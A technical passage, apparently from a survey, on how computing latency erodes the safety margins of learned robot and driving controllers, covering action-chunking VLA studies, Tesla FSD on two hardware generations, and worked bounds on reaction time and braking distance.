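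Huang and colleagues tested six systems, three of them nonlinear, and certified the chosen starting states in every case. An earlier method found a set for only one of the six, and that set was too small. Their computations took from 5 seconds to 12.5 minutes, although no system had more than two state variables. Like the grid methods in the last section, their tool suits only small models.

None of these controllers is a neural network, but the analysis could apply to the simple fallback controller in a Simplex design, as long as the fallback and the checker stay within their own limits on missed deadlines.

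### Why computing times vary

The analysis depends on the limit on misses, which engineers have to justify for real hardware. In driving software, computing time depends strongly on the number of objects, the density of the laser scan and the complexity of the scene, according to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Programs that compete for the same processor or memory cause further variation. A hot processor can also lower its clock speed until it cools. The computer may then miss several deadlines in a row, which would exceed a limit based on tests of a cool machine.

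Rare delays can be long. Engineers used the tracing tool *AutoTracer* to find software faults in an industrial driving system and cut its 99th-percentile latency by 300 ms. A car at 20 m/s travels 6 m in that time. The benchmark *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) scores safety-critical tasks by their 99.9th-percentile latency. A higher percentile would need more samples, and the designers wanted a test to take about a day rather than weeks.

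More hardware can shorten the slowest responses. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) studies a chip made of many small processing blocks and reports that assigning more blocks reduced the 99th-percentile latency of driving tasks from 130 to 30 ms. It also warns against simply dropping late tasks, because later stages may then act on old data.

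Learned driving controllers can fail abruptly as delay grows. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), several driving networks completed at least 91% of their routes with up to 100 ms of added delay, but at most 8% with 200 ms. At 200 ms, collision rates reached 83% to 100%. A network that usually responds in time could therefore fail during a run of slow cycles. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends reporting the whole distribution of latencies, because rare long delays often determine whether a racing car remains stable.

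Designers can also trade accuracy for speed. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues combine a fast but less accurate neural network on the machine with a slower, more accurate one on a remote server. They measure the effect of estimation errors by the width of the set of states the machine could be in. For example, if each estimate may be wrong by up to 20%, they carry that whole range forward from cycle to cycle and require the resulting set to stay below a fixed width.

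## A robot arm run by a large learned model, with delay and a moved camera

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robots from camera images, joint positions and a written instruction, often have billions of parameters. That is far too many for the proof methods in the earlier sections, so researchers have to rely on tests. In one test, a delay that did little harm in normal conditions caused many more accidents once the camera had moved.

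### Commands in chunks

A VLA is too slow to compute every command separately. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a 3-billion-parameter VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The robot needs a command every 20 ms, but the first stage of the computation alone takes 46 ms on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The model therefore outputs a chunk, a sequence of up to 50 future commands, and the robot carries out part of it before the next chunk takes over.

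The simplest method is to stop the robot and wait for each chunk. In an example from *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026), inference takes 150 ms and the robot pauses for three control steps after every eight, so it stands still for more than a quarter of the time. In asynchronous execution, the robot follows the old chunk while the model computes the next one. This avoids the pauses, but the new chunk is based on an image that is already old when the chunk arrives, and older still when the robot executes the later commands.

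Suppose a robot carries out 20 commands a second, takes a new image every 10 commands and needs 400 ms for inference. Each command starts between 400 and 850 ms after the image it is based on. The update period P is 500 ms and the latency L is 400 ms, so the reaction time is 900 ms. Instant inference would only reduce it to 500 ms, unless the robot also took images more often.

Inference time depends heavily on the platform. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for π0 ranging from 3 ms on a data-centre processor to 53 ms on a Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, and 273 ms on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. Software matters too. The newer model π0.5 took 221 ms per chunk on an RTX 3080 without compiled code, but *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured 32 ms on an RTX 4090 with optimised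 code and a single camera image.

### A test with 4,000 episodes

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested π0.5 on a simulated robot arm. In each of ten tasks, the arm had to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. They used 20 starting arrangements per task and ran each one with every combination of four camera angles and five delays, for a total of 4,000 episodes. They also gave the model the same random numbers each time, so episodes with the same task and starting arrangement differed only in camera angle and delay.

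They turned the main camera around the table but left the wrist camera in place. The robot used plain asynchronous execution, with a new image every 0.5 s. An episode counted as a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 N, about 1.5 times the highest force they had seen in normal trial runs.

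| Camera angle | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (usual position) | 4.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 30° | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| 45° | 6.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 60° | 21.5% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% |

A 400 ms delay raised the violation rate by 3.5 percentage points with the usual camera and by 37 points with the camera turned by 60°. The 33.5-point difference is the interaction between delay and camera angle (95% interval 25 to 43 points). If delay had added 3.5 points at both angles, the last rate in the table would be 25%. If it had multiplied both rates by the same factor, that rate would still be only 38%.

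The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve combinations of a turned camera and a delay, all with an angle of at least 45° and a delay of at least 100 ms. At 60° and 400 ms, it was positive in all ten tasks, but its size varied from 5 to 70 points across tasks.

A 200 ms delay is close to the 221 ms that the model needs on an RTX 3080. With the usual camera position, this delay made no visible difference to safety, and the arm still completed 94.5% of its tasks. With the camera at 60°, the delay raised the violation rate from 21.5% to 37.5%, so testing only in the usual position would miss the problem.

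Most violations happened in episodes where the arm also failed its task. At 60° and 400 ms, it succeeded in 6% of episodes, compared with 57.5% without delay. Failures also became more dangerous, because the share that involved a violation rose from 44% to 62%. A benchmark that records only success would not show this increase.

### Why the combined risk is larger

Suppose a gripper passes 10 cm from a glass. A moved camera shifts the gripper's path 6 cm towards the glass, and delay shifts it by another 6 cm. Either error alone is harmless because it is smaller than the 10 cm margin, but together they add up to 12 cm and the gripper hits the glass.

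Liu and Thapa Magar apply this argument to many episodes with different margins. Let F(m) be the share of episodes whose margin is at most m. If the camera uses up a margin u and delay uses up w, the violation rate is F(u + w), and the interaction is

I = [F(u + w) − F(w)] − [F(u) − F(0)].

The interaction is positive if F becomes steeper as m grows, which happens when very small margins are rarer than moderate ones. For example, let F(m) = (m/10)² for margins up to 10 cm. A camera error of 4 cm alone then causes violations in 16% of episodes, and a delay error of 2 cm alone causes them in 4%. Together the errors use up 6 cm of margin and cause violations in 36% of episodes, which is more than the 20% obtained by adding the separate rates.

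F cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep getting steeper. In the same example, errors of 9 cm and 5 cm cause violation rates of 81% and 25%, which add up to 106%. Adding failure rates measured one cause at a time can therefore overestimate the combined rate as well as underestimate it.

The margins for a moved camera and for delay can be summed if each is a worst case that still holds when the other error is present. Under that condition, a robot that keeps an extra 4 cm for the camera and 2 cm for delay is protected against both errors by the 6 cm total. A delay margin measured with the camera in its usual position may not meet this condition, because moving the camera can change how fast the arm moves. If the arm moves at up to 0.2 m/s with the usual camera position, a 400 ms delay requires 8 cm, but the same delay requires 20 cm if a moved camera makes the arm sweep across the table at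 0.5 m/s.

The experiment suggests that the two errors affect each other in this way. Liu and Thapa Magar measured how much successive chunks disagreed about the same future commands. On their scale, the disagreement averaged 0.58 in normal conditions, 0.71 with a 400 ms delay and 1.29 with the camera at 60°. If the effects added, the delay and the moved camera together would give 1.42, but the measured value was 1.81. This measure has no threshold like the one for violations, so the threshold argument probably explains only part of the interaction. The comparison is inconclusive because failed episodes last longer and may affect the averages.

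At a given camera angle, the amount of disagreement between chunks before any delay was added did not reliably predict which episodes delay would harm most.

### Limits of the study

Liu and Thapa Magar tested one model on one set of simulated tasks, and they describe their evidence as preliminary. The objects stayed still unless the robot touched them, so the results do not show what delay would do near a moving person. Turning the camera by 60° also moves it much more than a slight knock would. At 30°, only the 400 ms delay raised the violation rate noticeably.

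The delay was fixed within each episode, whereas a real computer's inference time varies, as it did on the model race car. The percentages are also specific to these tasks. They do not show the largest error a moved camera can cause in the model, so a designer cannot use them to set the two margins needed.

### Making successive chunks fit together

Asynchronous execution can cause a sudden jerk when the robot changes chunks. The old chunk may steer the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Averaging the two plans reduces the jerk but may send the arm into the obstacle. Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the new chunk continue the old one:

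1. Estimate how many commands the robot will carry out during the next inference, using the longest recent delay.
2. Fix that many commands at the start of the new chunk to their values in the old chunk.
3. Generate the rest from the latest image, staying close to the old plan at first and departing from it more freely later.
4. Switch to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The method works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several steps. At each step, the method pushes the result towards the old plan. The chunk must be at least twice as long as the delay, so a one-second chunk can cover a delay of at most 0.5 s.

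Black and colleagues ran 480 episodes on a real two-armed robot, with tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. With real-time chunking, adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not slow the robot's progress through its tasks. When the robot instead stopped and waited, it became slower as the delay grew. With two methods that averaged chunks, the added delay made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

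These tests measured speed and success, not collisions or contact forces. A smooth chunk can still be wrong if an object has moved since the last image, and the robot must follow the old commands until inference ends. If inference takes longer than any recent delay, the robot also switches to the new chunk at a point where the method did not fully constrain it to match the old plan.

Real-time chunking also adds delay. It lengthened inference from 76 to 97 ms in tests by Black and colleagues, and from 23 to 48 ms in tests by Tang and colleagues. *RAVEL* (2026) describes a way to shorten the delay by refining a rolling list of commands once per control step and releasing the first command each time.

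Keeping track of the old chunk becomes harder when the arm moves faster. Chen took a method that speeds up a robot's movements and ran it asynchronously with π0.5. Successes fell from 45 to 20 out of 50 because the robot lost track of how much of each plan it had carried out. Chen's own method corrects this, and in simulation it completed tasks at a rate 33% higher than the best alternative. But a faster arm also travels further during the same delay, so it needs a larger safety margin.

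### Predicting where the arm will be

VLASH, Tang and colleagues' method, gives the model the position the arm will have reached when the new chunk starts. If the arm's commands are small movements, this is the current position plus the movements left to make before then. The Segway's filter used the same idea by simulating the commands that had not yet taken effect.

Models tend to rely on the image and make little use of the arm's position, so Tang and colleagues also change the training. They pair each image with positions and commands from several steps later, and vary the number of steps. The same model can then run on computers with different delays.

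In fast simulated tasks with a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs, compared with 51.2% for plain asynchronous execution. On a real robot, π0.5 with VLASH returned 11 of 20 table tennis serves. π0.5 returned none when it instead stopped and waited, used plain asynchronous execution or used real-time chunking.

Tang and colleagues also calculated the longest reaction time from the measured inference times. A robot that carries out half a second of commands and then waits for inference may take 546 ms to react on an H100, a data-centre processor. Computing chunks continuously with VLASH reduces this to 46 ms, which counts only inference. The camera and motors added another 66 ms on the robot arm in the first section, which would bring the total to about 112 ms.

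VLASH predicts the arm's position but not the rest of the scene. If someone puts a hand in the arm's path after the camera takes an image, the model can't respond to it until it has processed a later image. The prediction can also be wrong if the arm slips, meets resistance or lags behind its commands.

### Training with random delays

Hobbs and colleagues added the previous command to a model car's state so that they could analyse late commands. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) describes the same remedy for training, where the controller receives past observations and commands as extra inputs.

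Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) do something similar for VLAs in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. For each training example, they pick a random delay, give the model the commands the robot would carry out during that delay, and train it to produce the rest of the chunk. This replaces the corrections real-time chunking makes during inference, so it adds no computing time on the robot.

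In simulation, the trained version outperformed the original at delays of two steps or more. On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, the two performed about equally well, but total latency fell from 135 to 108 ms with the trained version. The training covered delays of up to 200 ms. A designer has to choose this range in advance, and good results within it do not show what happens when a slower computer causes longer delays.

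Agouzoul compared these methods with A2C2, which uses a small second network to correct each command with the latest observation. The comparison used SmolVLA, a smaller model, in the same family of simulated tasks as the camera study. With 20 commands a second, the longest delay of 20 steps would last one second. The approximate success rates were:

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous execution | 61% | 10–12% |
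| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with delays of up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| Training with delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained with delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

VLASH had an unfair advantage here because Agouzoul gave it the arm's true future positions, which a real robot would have to predict. The ranking also changed between benchmarks. Training with random delays worked much better in a set of simpler physics tasks, so the best method in one test may not be the best for another robot. All the delays were constant, and Agouzoul did not measure safety violations.

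### Latency in the RobustRLlib benchmark

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning under many kinds of changed conditions, including delay. One test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and two of the strongest methods for making controllers robust. A delay of only 8 or 16 ms reduced the robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late command makes it fall.

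Changes to the robot's physics, such as its mass and friction, lowered the score even more. All the changes together lowered it more than any one of them did. But the separate losses add up to more than the whole score, so adding them would overstate the combined loss, as in the example with errors of 9 and 5 cm.

They also tested five controllers for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with command delays of 20 to 80 ms. The two controllers with the highest overall scores stayed upright for the full 20 s in only about a quarter of these episodes. A controller trained with SPiDR, which varies the physics and penalises actions whose outcomes are uncertain, survived most often. Its training included delays of 20 to 60 ms. These survival rates are averages over simulated episodes, so they do not establish a range of delays in which the robot is certain to stay upright.

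Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 in a simulation of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. They measured an execution delay of 83 ms on the real robot and tested shorter and longer delays in simulation. The strongest image blur reduced the model's performance to a third of normal, while the largest change in gravity reduced it to 95%. They varied these conditions one at a time, so the test does not show whether blur makes delay more dangerous.

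The tests of real-time chunking, VLASH and training with random delays did not combine delay with a moved camera either. Liu and Thapa Magar expect such methods to reduce the harm from delay but not to remove the interaction, because any remaining delay error uses up part of the same margin. They propose testing this by repeating their 4,000 episodes with these methods.

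## Tesla's driving model on two generations of hardware

In the robot-arm test, delay caused far more accidents once the camera had moved. Tesla's cars raise a similar concern, because the company runs one driving system on two generations of computers and cameras. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car using camera images and neural networks, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla built cars with the older hardware, Hardware 3, from 2019 until January 2024, and newer cars have Hardware 4.

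### The two computers and their cameras

Tesla's Hardware 3 can perform 144 trillion operations a second, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite for HW3 owners is rolling out now*. *主板烧到96℃能煎蛋！特斯拉老车主破大防：别更FSD V14 Lite* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives a figure of 720 trillion for Hardware 4, which is five times as many. The column cites no source for this figure, so the fivefold difference is uncertain.

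The difference in memory is better documented. Stumpf reports in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers* that Hardware 3 has half the memory of Hardware 4 and about an eighth of its bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read data from memory. In *Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles*, Alvarez (2026) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as putting Hardware 3's effective bandwidth at about 15% of Hardware 4's.

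Low bandwidth can make a large network slow, because the processor may have to read all the network's parameters from memory for every image. If reading them takes most of the computing time, the same network needs almost seven times as long at 15% of the bandwidth. As an illustration, suppose it needs 50 ms per image on Hardware 4 and therefore 333 ms on Hardware 3. If the computer processes one image at a time, the update period and the latency each grow by 283 ms, so a car at 20 m/s can travel 11 m further before it reacts. To avoid such a delay, Tesla needs a network that needs far less data from memory per image.

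The cameras differ too, but neither the release notes for Hardware 3's latest software nor Tesla's announcement of it gives their resolutions. Resolution affects detection range because more distant objects cover fewer pixels. If a new camera had twice as many pixels in each direction over the same field of view, a pedestrian 100 m away would cover as many pixels as one 50 m away does in the old camera. The detection range could then double, although it also depends on the light, the lens and the network.

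### From version 12.6 to v14 Lite

About 4 million Tesla cars have Hardware 3. These cars stayed on FSD version 12.6 from early 2025, while Hardware 4 cars moved to version 14. Tesla began releasing a smaller version, v14 Lite, to selected Hardware 3 drivers in June 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. It released v14 Lite more widely on 21 July.

Cars with the same driving computer did not all get the same functions. *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X* (Schock, 2026) reports that v14 Lite first reached older Model S and X cars in October, without the parking and reversing functions. So even a result for "v14 Lite on Hardware 3" would need to specify the car and the software release.

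Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that v14 Lite "distills the driving behavior" of the newer system into the older cameras and computer. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the teacher on many driving scenes and record its outputs, such as the path it would take.
2. Give the student the same scenes in the form its own sensors would provide.
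3. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce the average difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

According to Tesla's release notes, the Hardware 3 version learns to handle scenarios with the Hardware 4 version "as a guide". This description fits this procedure but gives few details.

A student trained this way can drive much like its teacher in common situations, but a small average error doesn't rule out a large error in a rare scene. Suppose the student brakes at the same moment as the teacher in 999 scenes out of 1,000, and one second later in the other. Its average delay is 1 ms, but in that one scene a car at 20 m/s travels an extra 20 m before braking.

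Distillation also cannot restore details that the older cameras miss. If a distant pedestrian doesn't show up in a Hardware 3 image, the student receives the same image it would on an empty road. The teacher can brake for the pedestrian and keep driving when the road is empty, but the student must respond the same way in both cases until the pedestrian becomes visible.

Even if the student copied the teacher's commands perfectly, it would repeat the teacher's mistakes, and its timing would differ because it runs on a different computer. For a safety analysis, v14 Lite is therefore a different controller on a different platform, and a bound for the Hardware 4 version would not automatically apply to it.

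### Tesla's statements on safety and reaction time

Elluswamy also wrote that v14 Lite brings "significantly improved safety", but the announcement includes no crash rates. Electrek reports that Tesla first released it to influencers and drivers with high Safety Scores, the company's rating of careful driving. Careful drivers probably have fewer crashes with any version, so experience from the first weeks cannot show whether v14 Lite is safer.

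In the release notes, Tesla lists better responsiveness to pedestrians, traffic lights and cars that cut in, again without figures. Tesla began releasing v14.3 to Hardware 4 cars on 7 April 2026. For that version, it rewrote the compiler, which translates the network into instructions for the processor, and the runtime, which runs them. Tesla reports that this made the system react 20% faster.

Clubic's *FSD v14.3* points out that Tesla doesn't name the version it compared v14.3 with, and that no one else has published such figures. Clubic estimates that the change saves several tens of centimetres at motorway speed. At 130 km/h, a 20% cut in reaction time saves 72 cm if the original time was 100 ms and 3.6 m if it was 500 ms, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much distance is saved. The percentage also doesn't show whether the slowest reactions improved as much as the typical ones.

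The wide release of v14 Lite in July was numbered v14.3.6, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla'da güncelleme krizi*. Hardware 3 may therefore use the rewritten runtime, but the shared version number is not evidence that its reaction time also fell by 20%.

### Reports of overheating

In August 2026, some owners of Hardware 3 cars reported that their computers had overheated since the update. Stumpf describes readings of up to 102 °C, about twice the computer's idle temperature. Tesla's software switches FSD off when the computer exceeds 90 °C and keeps it off until the computer cools. A few owners said they needed a new computer.

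It is unclear whether v14 Lite caused the overheating. A more demanding network could produce more heat, and the reports increased soon after the wide release. But DonanımHaber says the same fault code had appeared in Hardware 3 cars for years, mostly because of low coolant, trapped air or a blocked radiator. Stumpf calls the reports anecdotes, and many owners of similar cars had no trouble. The wide release also came in July, when hot weather in the northern hemisphere could have contributed. Separating these causes would require comparing failure rates in cars with and without the update at similar outside temperatures.

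An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures*, treats the update as the cause. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and adds no measurements, so it is not independent evidence.

A safety margin depends on what happens before the shutdown as well as after it. A hot processor may slow down, as the section on the model race car explained, but the owners' reports don't show whether Tesla's computer does. According to 凤凰网科技, a warning appears first, and a forced shutdown follows if the driver carries on. The driver has the time between the two to prepare to take over.

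### Recalls and investigations

One recall in official records applies only to Hardware 3. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a software release could keep the rear-view image blank for up to 11 seconds after the car powered up. The recall covered 218,868 cars. Tesla noticed the fault in an engineering vehicle on 10 April 2026 and began sending out a fix the next day. It knew of no resulting crashes or injuries.

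This case shows that a software fault can affect one generation of hardware and not the other. But the fault delayed the image on the driver's screen, and the report does not mention any effect on FSD, so the 11 seconds do not measure FSD's reaction time.

A different recall probably concerns Hardware 4. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) covers 239,382 newer cars whose computer board could short-circuit at power-up and disable the rear-view camera. Tesla estimated that 2% had the defect. The report doesn't name the hardware version, but the repair instructions published by NHTSA list a "Hardware 4.0" computer among the replacement parts. The two recalls involve different faults, so comparing the number of cars in each would not show which version drives more safely.

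NHTSA's main investigation of FSD in poor visibility, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), does not separate the two versions either. It describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

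In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested the hardware version of every car and the identification number of each car that crashed, so investigators could count crashes by hardware version. Calculating a crash rate for each version would also require mileage by version, but NHTSA requested mileage by car model and driving mode.

In an earlier letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla about cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane while using FSD. It also asks what hardware each car originally had and about any relevant differences between configurations. Tesla's answers could therefore be used to compare the two hardware versions, but the request isn't evidence that either is more dangerous.

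Public crash reports are of limited help. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in federal filings and the questions that redactions raise about what the public can learn from them. A report that a system was engaged also does not establish that it caused the crash.

### What a margin for each version would need

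A worst-case margin would need separate figures for the two versions:

- **Reaction time.** The analyst needs an upper limit that includes slow cycles and lost images, which Tesla's 20% figure cannot supply.
- **Detection range.** NHTSA has asked Tesla for maximum detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but the margin needs the shortest distance at which the system reliably detects each relevant obstacle.
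- **Braking.** The analyst needs the weakest braking to expect on the permitted roads and tyres. Outsiders can measure this on a test track. To follow another car, the distance rule also needs a limit on how hard that car can brake.
- **Behaviour when the computer slows or fails.** The 90 °C cut-off is public through press reports, but a bound also needs the longest delay before the cut-off and the car's behaviour during the handover.

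Temporary degradation matters for Hardware 4 as well. TuttoTech's *Tesla rilascia il nuovo Full Self-Driving v14.3* (2026) reports that v14.3 can keep control while the system is degraded and recover without the driver's help. This avoids unnecessary handovers, but the margin must also cover the car's reactions during that time.

For a stationary obstacle, a difference between the cameras could affect the highest safe speed much more than a 20% difference in reaction time. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s², reacts in 0.5 s and detects the obstacle at 80 m. The stopping formula from the section on drones gives a highest safe speed of 28.1 m/s. Cutting the reaction time to 0.4 s raises it to 28.7 m/s, while doubling the detection range raises it to 40.9 m/s. These figures are illustrative, not Tesla's, but they show why an analysis that compared only the computers could miss the larger effect.

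### What the driver's supervision changes

Both versions of FSD (Supervised) rely on the driver to catch mistakes. An attentive driver may see an obstacle that the cameras miss and brake before FSD does. Musk has said that Hardware 3 cannot run FSD without supervision, so cars with that hardware will always need a driver.

A driver who waits for an alert needs much more room. At 30 m/s, a person who takes 1.5 s to respond travels 45 m before braking, so an alert half a second before impact comes too late. A worst-case margin could include the driver's response only if there were an upper limit on how long drivers take to notice and respond to a problem, even when the system gives no alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on drivers' reaction times.

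Driver supervision also makes the two versions harder to compare from crash data. If Hardware 3 makes more mistakes but its drivers have learned to watch it more closely, the two fleets could have the same crash rate, even though Hardware 3 would need a larger margin without supervision.

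## Estimating the margin for a learned controller on a new computer

Tesla has not published the figures needed to estimate a margin for either version of its hardware, so this section works through an example with an invented robot and illustrative numbers.

The robot drives straight towards a fixed obstacle at 3 m/s. A learned controller chooses its commands, and a safety filter on the same computer brakes when the robot gets too close. Until then, the controller may accelerate the robot at up to 2 m/s². The brakes nominally slow the robot at 5 m/s², and at worst at 4 m/s². The robot's estimate of its distance from the obstacle may be wrong by 0.1 m.

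### The distance each computer needs

The filter lets the controller continue only if the measured distance is at least

D = e + vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b),

where e is the position error, v the speed, ρ the reaction time, a the controller's highest acceleration and b the weakest braking. This is the following-distance rule for cars with a stationary vehicle in front, plus an allowance for position error.

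As with that rule, a robot that passes the check has room to stop even if the controller accelerates fully for the whole reaction time, ρ = P + L. The states that pass form an inner approximation of the safe set.

| Computer | P | L | ρ | D at 3 m/s | Top speed with a 2.5 m sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 ms | 30 ms | 80 ms | 1.59 m | 3.91 m/s |
| Middle | 150 ms | 120 ms | 270 ms | 2.55 m | 2.95 m/s |
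| Slow | 400 ms | 350 ms | 750 ms | 5.44 m | 1.21 m/s |

With no delay, no position error and nominal brakes, the robot would need a margin of 0.90 m. On the middle computer, weaker braking adds 0.23 m, position error 0.10 m and delay 1.32 m. On the slow computer, delay adds 4.22 m, almost 2 m of it because the controller can accelerate. A controller that could not accelerate would need 3.48 m instead of 5.44 m.

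The last column of the table comes from setting D equal to the sensor range d and solving for the speed:

v = √(b(a + b)ρ² + 2b(d − e)) − (a + b)ρ.

At 3 m/s, the robot with the middle computer needs 5 cm more to stop than the sensor provides, and in the worst case it hits the obstacle at 0.6 m/s. With the slow computer, the robot would still be accelerating when it hit the obstacle at 4.3 m/s.

A designer can also start from the speed and work out the permitted delay. At 3 m/s with a 2.5 m range, ρ may be at most 260 ms, so with P = 150 ms the latency must stay below 110 ms. *Estimating Probabilistic Safe WCET Ranges of Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can help engineers divide such a budget among programs before choosing the hardware. The method searches for sequences of tasks that cause missed deadlines, then estimates which combinations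 of worst-case execution times would keep the probability of a miss below a chosen level.

### Bounding the latency

#### Static analysis

Static worst-case analysis derives a limit on running time from the program and the processor, without running the program. This is easiest when every image takes the same amount of computing. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes a driving network in which part of the computing is fixed in this way. That part is designed for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The operation that projects image features onto a map always takes about 930,000 clock cycles, or 4.7 ms at 200 million cycles a second.

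But the operation also reads data from memory, so it typically takes 52.5 ms. It took up to 88.7 ms when other programs saturated the memory. The static limits cover a total of 11.6 ms of computing per image, while the full network needs about 1.3 s.

Que and colleagues also ran a small test network 100,000 times on several computers. The slowest run took 1.5 times as long as the median on the FPGA, up to 4.4 times on a Jetson Orin and up to 23.6 times on a data-centre graphics processor. The FPGA ran nothing else and the data-centre processor belonged to a shared cluster, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it still shows that a typical latency is a poor guide to the longest one. If the middle computer's 120 ms were a median and the slowest cycle took 4.4 times as long, D would be almost 5 m, even with the same update period.

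#### Extreme-value statistics

Extreme-value statistics uses measured latencies to estimate rarer, longer ones. The analyst chooses a threshold u and fits a curve to the latencies above it. In the usual model, a latency above u exceeds it by more than y with probability

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, no latency can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

Suppose 1% of the middle computer's latencies exceed 100 ms, and σ is 3 ms. With ξ = −0.1, one latency in a million exceeds 118 ms, which supports the assumed 120 ms. With ξ = +0.1, one in a million exceeds 145 ms, and D grows by 13 cm. Out of 10,000 measurements, only about 100 would exceed 100 ms, too few to tell the two values of ξ apart reliably.

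*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applies the method to a radar system, using 10,000 processing times per configuration. Every fitted ξ was negative, and the one-in-a-million estimates were at most 1.3 ms above a simpler estimate. The paper describes the result as a high-confidence bound, not a proof.

Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025) point out in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* that there is also no definitive rule for choosing the threshold. They use an inequality that doesn't need one. For example, if latencies average 100 ms, at most 10% of them can reach 1 s, because if more did, those alone would push the average above 100 ms.

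Applying this argument to powers of the latency usually gives tighter limits. But one program in the driving software Autoware occasionally runs for a very long time, and its one-in-a-thousand limit was about twice the longest time observed. Toba and colleagues reduce such overestimates with functions that level off at large values. The averages still come from measurements, so the limits don't cover conditions absent from the measurements.

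#### Testing

If N independent runs all stay below a time limit, then with 95% confidence, the true fraction of runs that exceed it is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For 500 runs, this bound is 0.6%, the same as for the car in Ulm. At one cycle every 150 ms, the middle computer could therefore exceed the limit as often as once every 25 seconds on average. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs, all below the limit, or more than five days of continuous testing.

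The runs must also resemble real use. In the FPGA tests, 0.67% of cycles missed a 100 ms deadline when the computer had just been doing other work, compared with 0.07% after a fresh start. Testing only after fresh starts would therefore underestimate the miss rate for a computer that had been doing other work, no matter how many runs were made.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and hardware

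The weakest braking is one example of the difference between a real machine and its model. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure this difference for a robot's whole motion:

1. Put the robot in a random state and give it a random command.
2. Record how far its next state is from the model's prediction.
3. Repeat this N times and take the largest difference as the bound.

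A bound estimated from N trials holds for a new trial under the same conditions with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For small wheeled robots, 600 trials gave a bound that covers at least 99.5% of steps with 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 trials gave a bound with at least 97% coverage at the same confidence.

Akella and colleagues then added random errors of up to this size to the model and tested controllers in simulation. They accepted a controller if they could be 95% confident that at least 99% of its runs would be safe. On hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all 10. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the four-legged robot's result is weak evidence.

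The bound also applies to each step separately, so if 0.5% of steps exceed it, a run of 200 steps contains one such step on average. The simulations draw each error at random, whereas a worst-case analysis would have to assume that every error pushes the robot towards the obstacle.

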